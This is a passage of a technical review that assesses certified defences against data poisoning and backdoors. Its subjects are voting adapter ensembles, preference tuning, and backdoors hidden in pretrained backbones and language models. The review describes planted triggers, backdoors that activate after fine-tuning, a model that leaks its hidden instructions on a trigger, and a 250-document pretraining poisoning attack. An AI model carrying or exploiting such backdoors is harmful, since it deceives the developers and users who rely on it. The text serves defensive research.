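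A true median radius of 249 would require about 497 of the 500 adapters to agree in a typical case. This is possible because the adapters all start from the same model, but it would be surprising, since each saw only 100 examples of 150 tools. If the code used the printed formula, a median of 249 would require only that two tools shared almost all the votes, even if they split them equally. Ghitu and Wicker don't publish the vote counts, so the figure needs checking. Under either reading, the votes were more scattered with three adapted layers.

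They describe the median as resistance to poisoning of 0.5% of the data. Their definition counts insertions plus deletions, so replacing an example counts as two changes, and the guarantee covers replacement of only about half that share. They also don't report certified accuracy, which a developer would need to know how often the agent is guaranteed to choose the right tool under attack. If at least half of the calls have a radius of at least 249 and 33% of all calls are wrong, then between 17% and 67% are both correct and certified at that radius.

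Freezing the lower layers made the ensemble faster. The first 13 layers are the same for every voter, so the program can run them once and repeat only the last three. This cuts the number of layers run per token from 8,000 to 1,513, about a fivefold reduction, which is close to the measured speed-up of up to 5.9 times. Running all the adapters in parallel would also cut the delay but would need far more hardware.

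### Preference tuning with 20 adapters

Developers also fine-tune language models on human preferences. Each training example contains a prompt and two answers, one of which a person preferred, and training makes the preferred answer more likely. Someone who contributes false preferences can therefore influence which answers the model is likely to give.

Ghitu and Wicker used Anthropic's public dataset of preferences about helpful and harmless answers. They split it into 20 shards and, for each of three language models, trained one rank-64 adapter per shard. With 20 adapters voting on each token, even a unanimous vote can't guarantee stability against more than nine poisoned examples. The table shows how many tokens at the start of an answer were stable on average. In the run-off version, the adapters vote again between the two leading tokens.

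| Model | Voting method | 1 poisoned example | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Plain | 6.14 | 2.82 | 1.44 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| OLMo-1B | Run-off | 8.09 | 6.55 | 3.65 | 1.89 | 0.80 |
| Gemma2-2B | Plain | 5.75 | 2.55 | 1.26 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Gemma2-2B | Run-off | 8.31 | 5.92 | 3.18 | 1.74 | 0.78 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | Plain | 6.30 | 3.46 | 2.08 | 1.22 | 0.45 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | Run-off | 7.96 | 7.67 | 4.52 | 2.68 | 1.30 |

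The guarantee covers at best eight tokens, about half a sentence, against a single poisoned example, and at most about one token against nine. This is very weak protection for a dataset with many contributors.

Validity, the provable guarantee that an attacker cannot make the ensemble follow a harmful target, lasted longer. Ghitu and Wicker used the dataset's helpful but potentially unsafe answers as the harmful targets. The guarantee held for the first 20 to 25 tokens on average with one poisoned example, and for the first 8 or 9 with nine. All these figures depend on whether the code subtracts the votes the harmful token already has.

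The paper's summary highlights a better result of over 90% validity against nine poisoned examples, with guarantees of more than 20 tokens. This holds only when the attacker must spread one budget over a group of 100 prompts, as in LeFCert-C. When the attacker targeted a single prompt, the share of first tokens that remained valid was 55% for OLMo, 26% for Gemma and 39% for Qwen.

In a separate test, Ghitu and Wicker had the adapters vote on phrases of five tokens instead of single tokens, which cuts the computation needed to check validity to about a fifth. Later phrases in an answer were often more robust than earlier ones. They found that many answers had become a standard refusal by then, on which the adapters easily agreed, and they suspect that small shards strengthen this effect. Refusals are safe, but an ensemble whose certificates depend on them may not be very useful.

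They also conclude that supervised fine-tuning, as in the tool experiment, is much more secure than preference tuning. Their two experiments don't isolate the effect of the tuning method, because the tool experiment used 500 voters to choose among 150 tools and the other used 20 voters to write open-ended text.

### A measured attack on preference tuning

The same researchers also poisoned about 10% of the preference data, far more than any of their certificates cover. The attack trained the model to mention a chosen subject, such as Tesla, whenever a prompt ended with "What do you think?". They measured how much more often the poisoned model mentioned the subject than a model trained on clean data did.

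Voting reduced the attack's success in every comparison. The attack worked best on OLMo with Tesla as the subject, where the increase in mentions fell from 48.9 percentage points with a single model to 5.7 with the ensemble. For Qwen and immigration, the increase fell from 40.5 points to 2.9. Gemma was less susceptible, and the attack increased mentions by at most 13.3 points with a single model.

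The certificate can't explain this improvement, because an attacker who poisons 10% of a dataset at random will put poisoned examples in every shard and may corrupt all 20 voters. Shorter training is a more likely cause. The single model trained for 5,000 steps and each adapter in the ensemble for 250, so the adapters had less time to learn the trigger. Training a single model for 250 steps would have tested this, but Ghitu and Wicker don't report doing so.

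### Attackers who adapt while a model learns

Preference data often keep arriving after a model is deployed, so an attacker can watch how the model changes and choose the next false rating accordingly. This helps the attacker when future honest data are unpredictable. If the dataset is fixed, an attacker who knows everything about the training run gains no advantage from watching, because they can simulate the run in advance.

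*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) gives a certificate for this case. At each step, the learner receives one example, which comes from the attacker with probability ε and from honest users otherwise. The attacker sees the current weights θ before choosing an example. The certificate is an upper bound on the average loss over an unlimited number of steps.

To find it, they choose a function λ that assigns a number to every possible setting of the weights. If θ′ denotes the weights after the next update and ℓ(θ) the loss that the attacker wants to raise, let c be the largest possible value of

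E[λ(θ′)] + ℓ(θ) − λ(θ)

over all permitted weights and poisoned examples. The loss at any step is then at most c + λ(θ) − E[λ(θ′)]. When these bounds are added up over many steps, each λ term cancels against the next, and only the first and last remain. Their share of the average shrinks to nothing, so the long-run average loss is at most c. Bose and colleagues restrict λ to quadratic functions, which lets them search for a low c efficiently.

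Unlike AGT's intervals, this bound doesn't loosen as training continues, because the learning rules pull the weights back. Suppose a learner estimates an average by moving a tenth of the way towards each new number. The honest numbers average 0, and the attacker, who supplies 5% of the data, can send any number between −1 and 1. If the estimate starts at 0, its expected value never moves more than 0.05 from 0, however long the attack lasts and however the attacker adapts.

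Bose and colleagues derived the certificate for mean estimation and for a linear classifier trained with regularised hinge loss. They tested the classifier on two-class image tasks with 1% to 5% of the data poisoned, using features from a frozen backbone reduced to 30 dimensions. They chose the learning rate and regularisation strength on related tasks, such as telling 4s from 9s, before testing on 1s and 7s. Three simple attacks, including label flips, always did less damage than the certified bound allowed.

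The experiment closest to language-model training used HelpSteer, a public set of answers that people rated for qualities such as helpfulness. BERT, a frozen language model, turned each prompt and answer into features, again reduced to 30 numbers. A linear reward model then learned to predict the ratings from these numbers. Developers use such reward models to train language models. Poorly chosen settings made the reward model much easier to poison, and the certificate identified those settings.

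The bound limits average loss, so it doesn't protect any particular prediction. Computing it also requires knowing what honest data look like, which Bose and colleagues estimate from the training set. They leave deep networks to future work. Their certificate therefore covers a linear reward model on frozen features, but not a language-model adapter trained on that reward model's scores.

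## What the certificate does not cover: a backdoor in the pretrained model

Bose and colleagues' proof takes BERT as given, and the other certificates do the same with their backbones, so a backdoor in the backbone can survive in a fully certified model.

### The missing guarantee

In the definition of a certificate, only the fine-tuning dataset varies, while φ stays fixed. To rule out a backdoor in the backbone, a developer would have to compare φ, the backbone they downloaded, with φ₀, the one that clean pretraining would have produced. Let M(D, φ) be the head's weights after training on D with backbone φ, and let x ⊕ e be the input x with a trigger e added. The developer would want a proof that

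h_{M(D′, φ)}(φ(x ⊕ e)) = h_{M(D, φ₀)}(φ₀(x))

for every allowed dataset D′ and trigger e. An ordinary certificate does not imply this equation, however large its budget.

Suppose a backbone turns pictures of road signs into two numbers. Ordinary stop signs become (1, 0) and ordinary speed-limit signs become (0, 1), but any sign with a yellow sticker becomes (1, 0). A developer has 1,000 pictures of each sign, none with a sticker, and trains the strongly regularised classifier from ScaLabelCert, which adds up a picture's similarities to the training pictures. For a speed-limit sign with a sticker, each of the 1,000 stop-sign pictures adds 1 to the score for "stop", and the other pictures add nothing. Each flipped label lowers the score by at most 2, so the score is still positive after 499 flips, and the wrong answer, "stop", has a certified radius of at least 499. With 10,000 pictures of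 each sign, the radius would be at least 4,999. A large enough dataset can therefore certify the classifier against any given number of flipped labels, even though it still classifies every speed-limit sign with a sticker as "stop".

Ordinary tests would not reveal the backdoor, because the classifier is always right on signs without stickers and its certified accuracy on them against 499 flips is 100%.

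The other methods have the same gap, so a large certified radius is no evidence that the backbone is safe. In FCert, the picture with the sticker is at distance zero from every stop-sign example, so the wrong answer gets the largest radius the method allows. In a voting method, all the heads share the backbone and all vote for "stop". A classifier that uses only class names has an unlimited radius, but an attacker can control all its answers through the backbone.

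### Backdoors that survive in frozen layers

Yao, Li and colleagues showed in *Regula Sub-rosa* (2019) that real backbones can behave much like this example. They planted backdoors for classes that the pretrained model did not yet have. For instance, a company might download a model that recognises celebrities and adapt it to recognise its employees. An attacker who has photographs of one employee can alter the model beforehand so that any face with the trigger produces internal features like that employee's. The backdoor has no visible effect until the company adds the employee as a class.

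If the company freezes the altered layers, the layers above them receive almost the same input from a face with the trigger as from the employee's face. Yao and colleagues conclude that the backdoor will work with high probability no matter how training changes those upper layers. They tested this on four tasks, with a trigger that covered 4% of the image. In the main test, the attacker had between 3 and 50 images of the target class.

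| Task | Attack success | Attack success with one target image | Accuracy, altered backbone | Accuracy, clean backbone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 96.6% | 46.6% | 97.3% | 96.0% |
| Traffic signs | 100% | 70.1% | 85.6% | 84.7% |
| Faces | 100% | 92.4% | 91.8% | 97.4% |
| Irises | 100% | 78.6% | 90.8% | 90.4% |

The two accuracy columns are for the main test. Accuracy on faces fell by 5.6 points, but a developer who has only the altered backbone has no unaltered one for comparison. The attack depends on the same frozen layers that make the head easy to certify. Of the four defences Yao and colleagues tried, only training more layers disrupted the backdoor, and it could lower accuracy.

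Jia, Liu and Gong (2021), in *BadEncoder*, attacked image backbones pretrained on unlabelled pictures. They trained heads with two hidden layers on clean data for other tasks, then added a white square to the test images. The resulting classifiers assigned between 95.0% and 99.7% of these images to the attacker's chosen class. With clean backbones the figure ranged from 1.7% to 46.1%, and was highest where the chosen class was also the most common. Accuracy on ordinary images changed by less than one percentage point in most cases, but rose by 8 to 11 points on house numbers. The attack also worked on a Google backbone and on OpenAI's CLIP.

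This trigger was conspicuous, covering about a tenth of a 32 × 32 image. The attack also needs a reference picture that the finished classifier classifies correctly. It succeeded 99.7% of the time with one picture of a truck and only 0.2% with another, but using three pictures together raised the rate to 99.2%. Two standard detectors failed to identify the backdoored classifiers. PatchGuard, which certifies predictions against patches placed on test images, gave guarantees that Jia and colleagues judged insufficient.

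### Training every layer is not a reliable cure

A developer could try to erase any backdoor by unfreezing the backbone and training the whole network. Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) report in *Poison-then-Hide* that this reduces the success rate of Yao and colleagues' attack from 99% to zero. But Jin and colleagues also built a backdoor that is inactive when the attacker releases the backbone and becomes active after the developer trains all the layers on clean data.

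In one test, an attacker planted a backdoor in a pretrained model that a developer then tuned to classify aerial photographs. The trigger changed the prediction to "parking lot" for 87.5% of the photographs that showed something else, compared with 17.9% for the best earlier attack of this kind. On hospital tissue images, where the target was "no tumor", the new attack reached 71.8% and the best earlier one 63.3%. That lead is uncertain because both figures have margins of error of more than 12 points. The attacker must know roughly what task the developer has in mind and collect some similar images.

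Jin and colleagues tried seven defences. Six either left the backdoor in place, greatly reduced accuracy or failed once the developer fine-tuned the model again. The seventh found and repaired the backdoor, but it works only on CLIP models.

Language models have the same weakness. *Watch your steps* (2025) describes behaviours, such as inserting advertisements, that appear only after a user fine-tunes the model. This is unlikely to happen by accident, since an attack on Llama-3.2-1B that did not optimise for later fine-tuning never worked in that paper. *All-in-One* (2026) reports a less predictable case with Llama-3.1-8B, in which the attack was not designed to respond to fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning on clean Wikipedia text still activated the planted behaviour within 100 steps, and its success rate stayed above 90%. Fine-tuning on programming examples raised the rate to 14% at most, and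 it then fell to zero.

Other backdoors persist through fine-tuning. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), a language model that leaked its hidden instructions when given a trigger still did so about 40% of the time after fine-tuning on news classification. Its accuracy on the news task was 91.55%, against 91.68% for a model without the backdoor, so task accuracy did not reveal the backdoor.

Freezing the backbone preserves some backdoors, while full fine-tuning activates others. One advantage of freezing is that it prevents any later behaviour that requires a change in the backbone's own weights. Adapters may not share this advantage, because they change what the backbone computes.

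### How few documents an attacker needs

Yao, Jia and Jin and their colleagues all assume that the attacker can alter the backbone. With language models, an attacker may only need to publish text that ends up in the pretraining data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They report that 250 poisoned documents compromised models of every size to a similar degree, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

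*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest training run. It also notes that 100 documents were generally too few, and that the backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, which is simpler than a behaviour such as stealing data. The experiment does not establish that 250 documents could plant a complicated behaviour in the largest current models.

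Even so, it suggests how hard it would be to certify pretraining. The radius of a voting method is at most half the number of voters, so a guarantee against 250 inserted documents would need at least 500 separately pretrained models. Heads and adapters are small enough to train 500 of them, but almost no one could pretrain 500 large language models.

### An attacker who can reach both stages

An attacker who poisons pretraining by publishing web pages may also be able to contribute to a fine-tuning dataset. The certificates hold for any backbone, so the poisoned fine-tuning data can't change a certified prediction on x, even if the attacker designed the backbone and the data together. But x is an ordinary input, so the certificate on x doesn't rule out a backdoor that the attacker divides between the two stages.

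In the road-sign example, suppose the backbone outputs a third number, which is 1 if there is a sticker and 0 otherwise, and the sticker no longer changes the first two. Clean fine-tuning data contain no stickers, so the third number is always 0, its weight stays at its initial value of zero, and the sticker has no effect. A developer who tests the backbone with a cleanly trained head will find nothing wrong.

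The attacker then replaces a few fine-tuning examples with pictures of stickered speed-limit signs labelled "stop". The third weight grows, and if it grows enough, the sticker changes the answer. Signs without stickers have a third feature of 0, so this weight doesn't affect them and their certificates remain true.

Voting protects against this divided backdoor. If the attacker poisons n examples, at most n voters learn to respond to the sticker. The sticker can't change the result if the correct answer would lead by more than 2n votes with clean data. In the original example, the sticker makes every voter answer incorrectly even if no fine-tuning data is poisoned.

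A larger fine-tuning dataset may not dilute the attack. In the 250-document study, the number of poisoned examples needed for an attack during fine-tuning also stayed nearly constant as the amount of clean data grew.

### Altered test inputs, ordinary mistakes and new training runs

An attacker can also fool a model without any backdoor or poisoned data. In *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders*, Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026) study small image changes that an attacker computes from a public backbone without knowing the task. The altered images mislead even classifiers that developers have tuned on their own data. One earlier defence raised accuracy on such images from 35.6% to 62.3% but lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 82.0% to 68.7%.

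Lei and colleagues avoid most of that loss by combining three backbones and relying more on whichever is most confident. They train two to resist altered images and the third on the developer's own clean images. Their defence has no proof, and the third backbone brings back a problem that freezing had solved, since anyone who poisons the developer's images could affect all its weights.

The guarantee partly covers the backbone's ordinary mistakes. If a backbone gives two species of bird nearly the same feature vector, no head can separate them reliably, and the certified prediction may be wrong. Certified accuracy reflects such errors on the test set, but not on unfamiliar inputs such as photographs from a new camera.

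An AGT certificate also stops applying whenever a developer retrains the head with a new random seed or a new order of examples. Rose and Oprea instead certify predictions averaged over the randomness in training, which doesn't guarantee that any one trained model gives the same answer.

### Adding noise to defeat small triggers

No method yet proves the equation that would rule out an arbitrary backdoor. Some methods prove part of it by limiting how much a trigger can change the input.

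Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, certify a frozen image backbone against small changes to the test image. They average features over random noise, as Lai and colleagues do in LeFCert-L, but their bound also uses the stability of the particular image's features. Let c be the average cosine similarity between the features of the noisy copies and those of the original image, and let S = (1 + c)/2. If an attacker changes the image by a Euclidean length of at most ε, the cosine similarity between the averaged features of the altered image and the original features is at least

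2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − ε/σ) − 1,

where σ is the strength of the noise and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The bound applies when Φ⁻¹(S) is greater than ε/σ. For example, with σ = 0.5 and c = 0.9, a change of length 0.25 leaves a similarity of at least 0.75, and a change of length 0.5 leaves at least 0.48.

CLIP's own features are too unstable under noise for the bound to be very useful. On average, the similarity provably stayed above 0.5 only for changes of up to 0.10. Xia and colleagues raised this average to 0.46 by adding a trained denoiser before the backbone and a small correcting network after it, without changing the backbone's weights.

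They then trained a head to sort photographs into 50 ImageNet classes. With CLIP, certified accuracy was 72.6% for changes of up to 0.5 and 50.0% for changes of up to 1. Matching photographs to captions was much harder, because many captions are similar. CLIP found the right caption for 56.1% of photographs, but certified accuracy was only 10.8% for changes of up to 0.25.

The theorem holds for any backbone, including one with a backdoor. If a clean image's features are stable under noise and the trigger is small enough, the triggered image's averaged features must stay close to the clean image's, so the trigger fails. This defends against faint triggers, whoever planted them, but it wouldn't stop the sticker. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, placing a white square of 10 × 10 pixels on a mid-grey background changes the image by an L2 distance of 8.7. Even changing every colour value in a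 224 × 224 image by one shade out of 256 produces a distance of 1.5. The guarantee also doesn't help if the trigger is already in the scene, such as a real traffic cone in a photograph, because the bound then protects the features of the triggered image.

Rose and Oprea's framework covers altered training data as well as small triggers at test time. For each of its many models, it draws k training examples at random, adds noise to them and to the test input, and then takes a vote. Suppose the attacker has altered m of N training examples by a length of at most ε_f each, and the trigger has a length of at most ε_t. If s altered examples are in the sample, the noise can hide a total change of length √(sε_f² + ε_t²) to some extent. The attack can then shift the share of votes for any class by at most

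τ = Σ_s P(s) [2Φ(√(sε_f² + ε_t²)/(2σ)) − 1],

where P(s) is the probability of drawing s altered examples. The prediction is safe if the winning class leads by more than 2τ. Rose and Oprea also derive tighter bounds from other measures of the distance between two distributions, known as f-divergences.

Training each model on a small sample greatly reduces the lead required. Suppose σ is 0.5, and an attacker alters 600 of 60,000 images by 0.25 each and uses a trigger of length 0.25. If each model trains on 100 images, a typical sample contains about one altered image and τ is 0.27, so a lead of more than 54 percentage points is enough. If each model trained on the whole dataset, all 600 altered images would be present, τ would be almost 1, and no lead would be enough.

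Rose and Oprea certified over 45% of test images as correct on the task of telling handwritten 1s from 7s, when 2% of the training images were altered by changes of length up to 1. An earlier method that adds noise without sampling certified nothing useful beyond 0.5%. But guessing is right about half the time, so 45% is a weak guarantee. Limiting the size of each change helps only when the limit is tight. On all ten digits, the certificate for changes of length 2 was almost the same as for unlimited changes.

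The framework treats the whole learning procedure as a black box, so its guarantee would still hold if that procedure included a backdoored pretrained model. It would cover the divided backdoor if the triggers in both the training and test images were small enough. It would not stop an attack that uses a visible sticker as its trigger, and it does not protect an image that already contains the trigger.

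### A certificate for poisoned language models

In *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing*, He, Yin and colleagues (2025) aim to provide the missing guarantee that a fine-tuned model with a backdoor from pretraining will classify a triggered text as a clean model would classify the original text. The trigger may insert, delete, replace or swap tokens, up to a fixed share of the text.

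The method adds noise to the ten layers nearest the output during fine-tuning, then makes 20 copies of the model with different noise. It searches each text for the passages that most affect the model's output and randomly edits those passages more often than the rest, to try to destroy the trigger. It then takes a vote of the copies' outputs.

The proof assumes that on ordinary texts the noisy model gives the same answers as a model fine-tuned from a clean backbone. A developer can't check this, because the clean model doesn't exist. He et al. argue that a small learning rate makes the assumption approximately true. But a small learning rate keeps the weights near those of the poisoned model, which may not be close to the clean ones. The assumption is still plausible for a stealthy backdoor, which barely affects ordinary texts.

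The proof also depends on finding the trigger. If the method edits each token of an m-token trigger with probability ω, it edits all of them with probability ω^m. The certificate requires the winning class's share of the vote to exceed one half by more than 1 − ω^m. Even if all 20 copies agree, they show only that this share is at least 0.86, at 95% confidence, so ω^m must be above 0.64. For a seven-token trigger, the method must edit each token with a probability of about 94%. If it searches in the wrong place, the true probability is much lower and the certificate may be false.

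He et al. report average certified radii of 29% to 37% of the tokens on three classification tasks. They describe the radius as the largest share of tokens that can change while the prediction stays correct with high probability, which sounds more like a test than a proof. Their defence made attacks on BERT less successful, but success rates remained high. The strongest attack on film reviews succeeded 45.1% of the time, compared with 52.6% under an earlier certified defence. With LLaMA3-8B, the figure was 26.8%. The successful attacks must have fallen outside the certified radius or broken one of the assumptions.

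This method could work against a text version of the sticker, such as a single rare word, if the random edits removed the word. It would be much less likely to stop a trigger spread over a whole text, such as a writing style. It also leaves little of the backbone frozen in a small model such as BERT-base, since ten layers are most of its 12.

### The case for trusting the backbone

A backbone is a single file from one organisation, whereas a fine-tuning dataset may have many contributors and change every week. A developer can check a backbone once and use it for many tasks, so even a slow and expensive check may be worthwhile. Jia and colleagues point out that their attack works only if the developer takes a backbone from an untrusted source. One of the two attackers they consider is a third party who republishes an altered copy. A developer would detect the change by comparing the file's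 cryptographic fingerprint with the original publisher's.

Freezing also keeps the developer's inspection of the backbone valid, because fine-tuning doesn't change the backbone. With full fine-tuning, every new model would need another inspection, because training on clean data can activate a hidden behaviour.

The fingerprint can't reveal whether the publisher was dishonest, or whether an honest publisher's pretraining data contained poisoned documents. If the one inspection misses a backdoor, every model built on the backbone inherits it. Because the backdoor is divided, testing the backbone with one clean head isn't enough. An inspector would have to look for triggers in the feature vectors. DECREE, one of the seven defences that Jin and colleagues tested, does this by searching for unusually small patterns that could serve as triggers, but it did not reliably stop their attack.

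Leaving the pretrained model outside the certificate is most reasonable when the publisher controlled what went into pretraining and the fine-tuning data come from strangers, because the certificate then covers the less trustworthy source. Certifying the head does little for a developer who downloads an unknown backbone and fine-tunes it on carefully checked data, because the backbone is then the less trustworthy source.
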